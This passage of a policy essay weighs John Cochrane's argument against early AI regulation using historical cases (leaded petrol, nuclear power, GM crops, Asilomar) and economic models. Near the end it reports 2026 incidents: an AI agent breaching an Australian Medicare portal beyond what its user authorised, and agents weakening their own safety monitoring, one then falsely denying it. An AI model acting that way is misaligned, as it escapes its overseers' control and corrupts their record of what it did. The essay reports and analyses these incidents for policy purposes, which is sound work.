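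The committee found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed. It also warned that wider use might reveal dangers that a short study could miss, and asked the government to keep investigating. But for the next four decades, scientists paid by the industry did most of the research. The Environmental Protection Agency ordered the first cuts in lead in 1973, and a ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect in 1996. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990, largely because petrol contained less lead.

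Cochrane's method relies on experience to reveal a harm. Aircraft crashes are hard to miss, but the lead in petrol lowered children's IQ by a few points, and no parent could have traced that to car exhaust. The public learned very little from fifty years of use because hardly any independent researchers were measuring the effects. By the time the evidence was strong, nobody could undo the damage to people who had already grown up. Cochrane could reply that regulators failed too, since government officials examined leaded petrol in the 1920s and cleared it. That is true, but their mistake was to let sales resume without arranging the research that could have shown they were wrong.

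### Nuclear power

Congress created a licensing system for private reactors in 1954, three years before the first large American nuclear plant started producing electricity. In a passage that Sooran reproduces, Cochrane says that regulators killed the industry in the 1970s because people feared low doses of radiation. Utilities did stop ordering reactors, and they burned coal that reactors might have replaced. The added air pollution probably killed many people. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that the world's nuclear plants had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution.

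It is less clear how much of this was due to safety rules. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) breaks down the rising cost of American plants. "Soft" costs outside the standard reactor hardware, such as supervising labour, caused more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building, a thick shell that holds in radiation after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explain only part of that. The effects of safety rules are hard to separate from other causes, because a rule that changes halfway through construction also creates more supervision and redesign. In the 1970s, utilities also faced high interest rates and weaker demand for electricity than they had expected.

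The dates also fit Cochrane's argument poorly. Utilities ordered many reactors under the 1954 licensing system, and regulators made the rules stricter and more expensive later, when they already had years of operating experience. Nuclear power is good evidence that safety rules can cost more than they are worth, but it provides little evidence that writing them early makes them expensive.

### Modified crops

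Genetically modified crops fit Cochrane's argument better. In 1990 the European Community began requiring official approval to release modified organisms, four years before the first modified food crop, a slow-ripening tomato, went on sale in the United States. From 1998 European governments approved no new modified crops for about six years. Farmers in the European Union have since grown essentially one, an insect-resistant maize grown mainly in Spain, although Europe imports large amounts of modified soya as animal feed. A 2016 review by the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that modified crops were less safe to eat than others. Experience did not confirm the fear behind the early rule, but most of the restrictions stayed in place.

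Cochrane weakens a good case by overstating it. In his 2024 essay, he says that rice enriched with vitamin A "has saved the eyesight of millions", but farmers have grown far too little for that to be true. In 2021, the Philippines became the first country to approve the rice for commercial planting. Farmers there harvested roughly 100 tonnes in 2022, enough to feed fewer than a thousand Filipinos for a year, and a court revoked the permit in 2024. On the Cato Institute podcast, Cochrane made the more defensible complaint that opponents are trying to keep the rice from children in poor countries.

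The World Health Organization has long estimated that vitamin A deficiency blinds at least 250,000 children a year, so the potential benefit of golden rice is real. In *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition*, Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman (2014) estimated that delay led to the loss of 1.4 million years of life over a decade in India alone. Their calculation assumes that the rice was ready for farmers in the early 2000s. But the first version contained too little of the nutrient, and breeders later had trouble with yields, so opponents caused only part of the delay.

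### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

The early restrictions on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, turned out very differently. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments voluntarily. They worried, for example, that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions that increased with the estimated risk. For some experiments, the precautions included weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

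The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, issued guidelines along these lines in 1976. No harm appeared, and the NIH began to relax them at the end of 1978. By 1982 American patients could buy human insulin made by modified bacteria.

The feared accidents never happened, so Cochrane could fairly call the pause unnecessary. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, soon came to that view. But the pause was short and did little harm, and the rules that followed did not stifle the field or become permanent. The NIH could change its guidelines without an act of Congress, which considered several bills on the subject in 1977 and passed none. The scientists under the rules had good reason to collect evidence for loosening them. Cochrane, who trusts academia and civil society more than federal agencies, might count Asilomar as an example of what he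 wants.

### Regulatory capture

Cochrane's main explanation for bad rules that survive is capture. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that an industry usually seeks out regulation, which then operates "primarily for its benefit". A government can do things that firms cannot do for themselves, such as keeping out newcomers or fixing prices. A few firms each gain a great deal from these favours, so they give politicians money and votes in return, while each customer loses too little to organise against them. Cochrane adds on the podcast that officials depend on firms for expertise, since bankers know more about banking than the people who write their rules.

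Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air routes and fares, had allowed no new major airline since 1938. According to Brookings, the board kept competitors off regulated routes, so airlines had little reason to cut costs. After Congress began to abolish these controls in 1978, new airlines entered and fares fell. Cochrane concludes from this and similar cases that the old warnings about safety and market failure were wrong.

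For airlines, however, Congress removed the controls on fares and routes but kept the safety rules. The Federal Aviation Administration still certifies aircraft and licenses pilots, and flying became much safer while competition increased. Brookings notes that the agency knows far less about aircraft technology than the airlines do. Cochrane's worry about what regulators know therefore applies to safety too, but the agency's lack of knowledge did not prevent the improvement.

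Even the first federal air regulator, William MacCracken, was later involved in a dispute over favouritism. He helped write the 1926 act and then enforced it, leaving government in 1929. In 1930 he chaired meetings at which officials divided up airmail routes, and three large airlines received most of the contracts. Smaller operators protested, the government cancelled the contracts in 1934, and Congress held MacCracken in contempt for refusing to testify, according to the FAA. The scandal concerned the award of contracts, not pilots' licences or inspections. Regulatory capture is most tempting where officials decide which firms may compete, and requiring approval before AI models are released would give officials some of that power.

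Cochrane says this has already started. In his 2024 essay, he accuses "Big Tech" of using fear about AI safety to "squash open source and startups". He thinks the big companies want to protect their investment in their models. On the podcast, he says each model has a "half-life of about six months".

The motive is plausible, but the companies' lobbying only partly fits it. In 2024 California's legislature passed a safety bill, SB 1047, aimed at models costing more than $100 million to train. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. Large companies may still want a mild rule that only they can afford to follow, so their opposition to a stricter one doesn't rule out the motive. But firms can also profit from having no rules. Wealthy car owners and manufacturers lobbied against the red flag laws, as John Q recounts, and Andreessen, who invests in technology companies,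 also has money at stake.

### Which harms leave time to learn

Cochrane thinks one technology, gain-of-function research, did need regulating. Scientists doing this research give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily, so that they can study them. In his 2024 essay, Cochrane says that Covid-19 was "almost certainly" the first pandemic caused by an engineered virus, and that this research "was the one needing regulating". Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about where the virus came from. But if Cochrane is right, the "concrete understanding" he wants before regulating came from a pandemic that killed millions of people.

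He mentions the case to show that people had feared modified maize when they should have feared modified viruses. That is fair of the public, but specialists had been arguing about the danger of modified viruses for years. In 2011 researchers made a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, and in 2014 the US government paused funding for some work of this kind.

Waiting worked tolerably well for aircraft because the harm grew slowly. Each crash killed a limited number of people, and a regulator who acted a year late allowed one more year of crashes. An epidemic that doubles every few days gets out of control before a legislature can debate it. Airlines can also ground a faulty aircraft the day after an accident, but nobody can recall a virus once it is spreading. Slow harms are easier to handle only if someone can see them. The harm from leaded petrol was hard to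 see, so people learned less from fifty years of using it than from a few years of airmail.

Early rules did the least damage when officials could easily drop them. The NIH loosened its guidelines within three years, whereas changing Europe's rules on crops required agreement among governments whose voters disliked the technology. But when rules are easy to change, officials may relax one they should have kept. The US government lifted its pause on gain-of-function funding in December 2017 and replaced it with case-by-case review, two years before Covid-19 appeared.

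## Whether uncertainty favours waiting on AI safety rules

Even if Cochrane is right that nobody can foresee what AI will do, that uncertainty can be a reason for governments to act as well as a reason to wait. Whether waiting makes sense depends on how much harm would come from acting needlessly or too late, and how likely the action is to help.

### A worked example

Imagine a rule that costs society 10, in any unit, and a harm that has a 5 percent chance of happening without it.

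If people can stop the harm once they see it, the harm might cost 100. The expected loss from waiting is then 5 percent of 100, or 5. The rule costs more than that, so waiting is better.

If the harm is irreversible, it might cost 1,000. At the same 5% chance of harm, the expected loss is now 50, so a rule that costs 10 and prevents the harm is worth five times its cost. Officials know no more about the future than before, but waiting to learn from experience now risks a much larger loss.

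But rules often fail. If this one prevents only one such harm in ten, it saves 5 and still costs 10, so waiting is again the better choice. This is Cochrane's best reply to people who worry about catastrophe, since he expects officials who know little to write rules that fail to prevent the harms they target. He could add that bad rules tend to last. If the 10 is an annual cost and an industry lobbies to keep the rule, the total cost reaches 50 after five years, the most that a perfect rule would have saved.

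Cochrane would also doubt the 5 percent, because nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes to count. On the Cato Institute podcast he called research on what climate change will do to the economy in 100 years "extraordinarily low quality", because it is so hard to know. But a rule that reliably prevents the irreversible harm is worth adopting if the chance of harm is above 1 percent, and a rule that works one time in ten is worth adopting if the chance is above 10 percent. Someone who says the chance is unknowable can't also say that it is below 1 percent. To justify waiting, Cochrane must argue either that the risk is low, which is a forecast, or that rules achieve little, for which he has better evidence.

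### Two economic models

Economists have built formal models of this choice, and two of them have opposite policy implications. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows whether the new technology will turn out to have disastrous uses, but each year without a disaster gives people more reason to think it won't. If a disaster happens, some of the industries that have switched can't switch back, and a more capable technology does more damage.

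An industry should therefore switch when its gain from the new technology outweighs the expected loss from being stuck with it after a disaster. Industries that could do little damage should switch first, and the most dangerous should wait until people are fairly sure the technology is safe. In a numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 percent chance of disaster and assume that any disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive. Twenty years without a disaster would lower the chance to about 8 percent. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent. Faster progress means adoption should be slower in this example, because it makes a disaster worse and because a short delay gives up little when most of the benefits are far in the future.

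The planner in Acemoglu and Lensman's model does not predict whether disaster will come, although Cochrane accused Acemoglu of wanting to predict the unpredictable. The planner does need probabilities, and for these Acemoglu and Lensman started with a survey in which AI experts' median estimate of existential risk was about 10 percent. They doubled that estimate to allow for lesser disasters. The 40-year figure is no more reliable than the survey.

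Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger as time passes, however few industries use the technology. Gans (2024), an economist at the University of Toronto, changes this one assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. He assumes that people learn only by using the technology, and learn more the more widely they use it, so they learn nothing by waiting.

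Suppose that using AI everywhere brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but that there is a 40 percent chance it also does damage of 3 in each period. The average result in the first period is a loss of 0.2, so a planner who considered only that period would refuse. But using AI everywhere in the first period, as a trial, reveals whether it is harmful. Society can then stop if it is, and gain another 1 if it isn't. The 60 percent chance of that further gain is worth 0.6, so the trial yields an average gain of 0.4 over the two periods. If society were unable to stop, it would lose another 0.2 on average in the second period, and the trial would be a mistake.

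Gans accepts that when adoption is irreversible, even an optimistic planner should slow down, although a mildly pessimistic one might allow a little use in order to learn. In a separate commentary, Gans (2024) recommended more small-scale experiments and ways to make adoption easier to reverse.

The two models therefore differ on whether people can discover a harm without widespread use, which varies from harm to harm. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use. Cochrane says nobody foresees social effects of this kind, and Gans's case against delay is strong for them. But a developer can test before release whether an AI model finds flaws in software or gives useful advice on making a pathogen. Users are inventive, so such tests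 miss things, but they provide some evidence about harms that would be very hard to reverse.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. In their model, a regulator doesn't know how the developer learns or how far the developer's interests differ from the public's. They prove that an adjustable speed limit gives the regulator the best guaranteed result. The regulator caps how far the developer may scale up the technology in each period, lets it go slower than the cap, and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives.

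All three papers assume a regulator who wants what is best for society, so they test Cochrane's claims about knowledge but not his claims about government. In practice, a large company might lobby for a speed limit that slows its competitors more than itself. In another paper, Gans finds that making firms liable after harm occurs often works better than restricting them in advance. This finding is closer to Cochrane's preference for courts. But a company can't pay more in damages than it owns, so liability only weakly deters the largest harms.

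### Building capacity first

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, agree with much of what Cochrane says. They think governments have been terrible at predicting technology, and cite a 1992 American law on home taping that personal computers made mostly obsolete almost at once. They also presume that new technologies usually do more good than harm. For now, they would avoid heavy rules but spend a great deal on preparing governments to regulate well if they have to. Governments would hire experts, collect information from developers, protect whistleblowers, test models and help companies guard against theft.

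Winter and Bullock differ from Cochrane over how quickly a government can respond. Cochrane expects people to deal with problems when they appear. Winter and Bullock argue that it takes years to recruit scarce experts and set up secure testing, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious will act too late or rush into harsh and incompetent rules. Anyone who thinks ignorant officials write bad rules has a reason to want better-informed officials before an emergency.

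They give the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, many of them critical. A company could probably have legally released a similar model to the public without warning. An official with no access to developers' test results might have learned about it from the first attacks.

Cochrane is suspicious of calls to study AI. On the podcast he said that economists already produce an enormous number of papers about it, and that the "We Must Act Now" statement sounded like a request for research subsidies. His criticism of economists may be fair, but more academic papers would not give officials the test results that developers hold.

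A better objection is that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock answer that elected politicians can supervise the agencies, but that won't reassure anyone who shares Cochrane's opinion of politicians. They also go too far on spending when they say that a measure with a 5 percent chance of helping would be justified "a thousand times over" because the stakes are so high. That reasoning would justify almost any programme, including useless ones.

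### How much foresight each rule requires

Cochrane's argument most weakens the case for rules that depend on a forecast, and AI rules differ greatly in how much forecasting they require. The table orders them from least to most.

| Rule | Example | What officials must judge in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and published safety frameworks | California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act | Which events are serious and which broad risks a developer should address |
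| Independent audits | Illinois's SB 315 | What auditors should check |
| Pre-release approval | MONITOR Act proposal, Amodei's proposal | Which models are dangerous and how much risk is acceptable |
| Steering AI towards chosen uses | Favouring AI that complements workers | How AI will change work and society, and which changes are better |

Reporting rules require the least foresight because they are meant to collect experience. California's law has been in force since January 2026 and gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Both also require large developers to publish their plans for managing serious risks, which the leading companies already did voluntarily.

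Someone still has to define what counts as an incident. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes legal uncertainty about the scope of the European Union's reporting requirement. According to a summary on the website aritang, the economist Roland Fryer raised a more basic objection in The Wall Street Journal, arguing that rules like New York's produce paperwork without revealing a company's true risks. That is possible if companies fill their frameworks with generalities, but it is harder to be vague about a break-in that has already happened.

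Audits can help with Fryer's problem, since an outsider checks what the company says. Illinois will require annual audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Checking whether a developer follows its own plan requires little foresight, though deciding whether the plan is good enough requires more. If only a few firms can afford the audits, Cochrane's worry about newcomers also applies.

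Pre-release approval requires officials to judge what a model will do before the public has used it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), but Congress has not passed it. In June 2026 Amodei proposed a narrower system, in which any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would undergo independent testing before release (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Testers would look for cybersecurity dangers, help with biological weapons, the ability to speed up automated research in dangerous fields, and the potential to escape human control. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release.

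OpenAI's proposal, made eight days before Anthropic's, did not let the evaluator block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The difference matters for Cochrane's argument because an evaluator who can only publish a warning does limited damage by being wrong, whereas one who can block a release may keep a useful model from everybody.

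A computing threshold is a forecast about which models will be dangerous, and such forecasts can quickly prove wrong. Winter and Bullock cite SB 1047's $100 million threshold. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model. If the bill had become law, legislators would have had to pass another to change the figure. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions, which would make mistakes easier to correct but give more power to the officials whom Cochrane distrusts.

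Steering AI requires the most foresight. To favour AI that complements workers, officials would have to know which systems will do so, and the same system may help one worker and replace another. Cochrane's argument is strongest here. On the podcast he also attacked an order by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that proposed worker-owned companies and subsidised jobs, calling them "the same old answers in search of a new question". But Newsom also asked officials to review early warning signs of labour-market disruption, which would help governments wait intelligently.

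### Approval and censorship

Cochrane fears that a regulator would become a censor. Chatbots pass knowledge from some people to others, he said on the podcast, so a power to approve them is "catnip for censorship". He predicted that an American regulator would begin by asking a model who really won the 2020 election. China's government already censors what models say about the Tiananmen Square massacre.

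In the 2024 essay, as Sooran quotes it, Cochrane cites *Murthy v. Missouri*, a lawsuit over federal officials who had pressed social media companies to remove posts, many of them about Covid-19. He says the officials used the threat of regulation to censor. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, so it did not decide whether the officials had broken the law.

Limiting approval to named hazards answers much of this objection. A tester can check whether a model can break into a hospital's network without evaluating its answers about an election. Congress could forbid the regulator to consider political content and let developers appeal to a court. Leath (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI* that Amodei told ABC News the government would block models only "in a narrow way".

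The boundary is less clear in biology. A regulator worried about pathogens could push developers to make their models refuse legitimate questions about vaccines or the origin of Covid-19. Cochrane says models already give "the party line on vaccines".

Informal pressure is harder to prevent. An official who can hold up a valuable release may not need to censor anything openly, because the company will want to please that official in other matters. In a recent example from outside model approval, Winter and Bullock say the Department of War appeared to be punishing Anthropic for lawful positions it took in a contract negotiation, by abusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies. A narrow statute reduces the risk of censorship, but Cochrane is right that officials can use any power to block a release as a threat. A duty to report incidents gives them much less leverage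 over companies.

### The incidents of 2026

Cochrane wants governments to wait until dangers appear before regulating, and some now have. By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases, most from May or June, in which its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) misbehaved, according to Fortune. In June an agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and the Australian government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

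These are the kind of experience Cochrane asks for, because they involve real systems and a specific failure, in which an agent goes beyond what its user had any right to authorise. The Medicare breach also meets his market-failure test, since it affected people who had no part in the transaction between OpenAI and its user. Cochrane could not have considered the breach, because he recorded the podcast in July, before the Australian government knew of it.

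It is less clear which rules the incidents justify. Cochrane could say that people learn from small accidents, as they did with aircraft, and that laws against computer intrusion already exist. It is also hard to judge how common such behaviour is from nineteen cases without knowing how many tasks the agents performed. The delay of about three months is much better evidence for prompt reporting than for pre-release approval, because a government can't learn from an accident it hasn't heard about.

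Two later cases are harder to reconcile with a policy of waiting. According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI said on 20 October that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and that one had then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. As with leaded petrol, the harm may be hard to see, because an agent that switches off monitoring can leave its developer with less evidence of what went wrong.

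### Loss of control and extinction

Cochrane does not address the possibility that people could lose control of AI or that it could cause human extinction, either on the podcast or in the long passages of his 2024 essay that Sooran reproduces. When Bourne asks which risks should rank above job losses, and mentions cyberattacks, fraud and military misuse, Cochrane answers that "unknown unknowns" rank much higher. He then returns to the example of early aircraft.

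This gap is serious because Cochrane's claim that there has "always been time to learn" applies least to these harms. Nobody could write a better rule after human extinction, and people who had lost control of an AI system might be unable to correct it even if they understood their mistake. Cochrane could reasonably consider such outcomes very unlikely, but then he would have to defend a forecast about the technology.

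The argument from extinction risk also has a weakness, because a large enough loss in the worked example would justify almost any rule, even one that hardly ever works. Winter and Bullock object that the potential benefits may be just as large, since AI could help to prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. They also doubt that restricting AI in democracies would lower the long-run risk, because research would continue in authoritarian countries. Cochrane similarly says that China would carry on if the United States slowed down. That is a good reason to doubt that American rules alone would prevent a catastrophe, but it does not mean there would be time to learn from one afterwards.
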